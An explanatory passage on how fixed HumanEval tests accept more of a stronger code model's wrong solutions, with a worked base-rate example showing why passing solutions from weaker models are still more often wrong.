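As models improve, fixed tests may catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that a passing solution from a weaker model was more likely to be wrong. These findings can both be true because weaker models write more wrong solutions. Suppose a weak model gets 10 of 100 problems right and a strong one gets 90 right. At Iyengar's acceptance rates, the tests would accept about one of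 the weak model's 90 wrong solutions and three of the strong model's 10. About 12% of the weak model's passing solutions would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

A user of the stronger model would be better off, even though the tests would stop only 69% of its mistakes, compared with nearly 99% of the weak model's. Iyengar therefore recommends remeasuring a check's error rates whenever the model changes.
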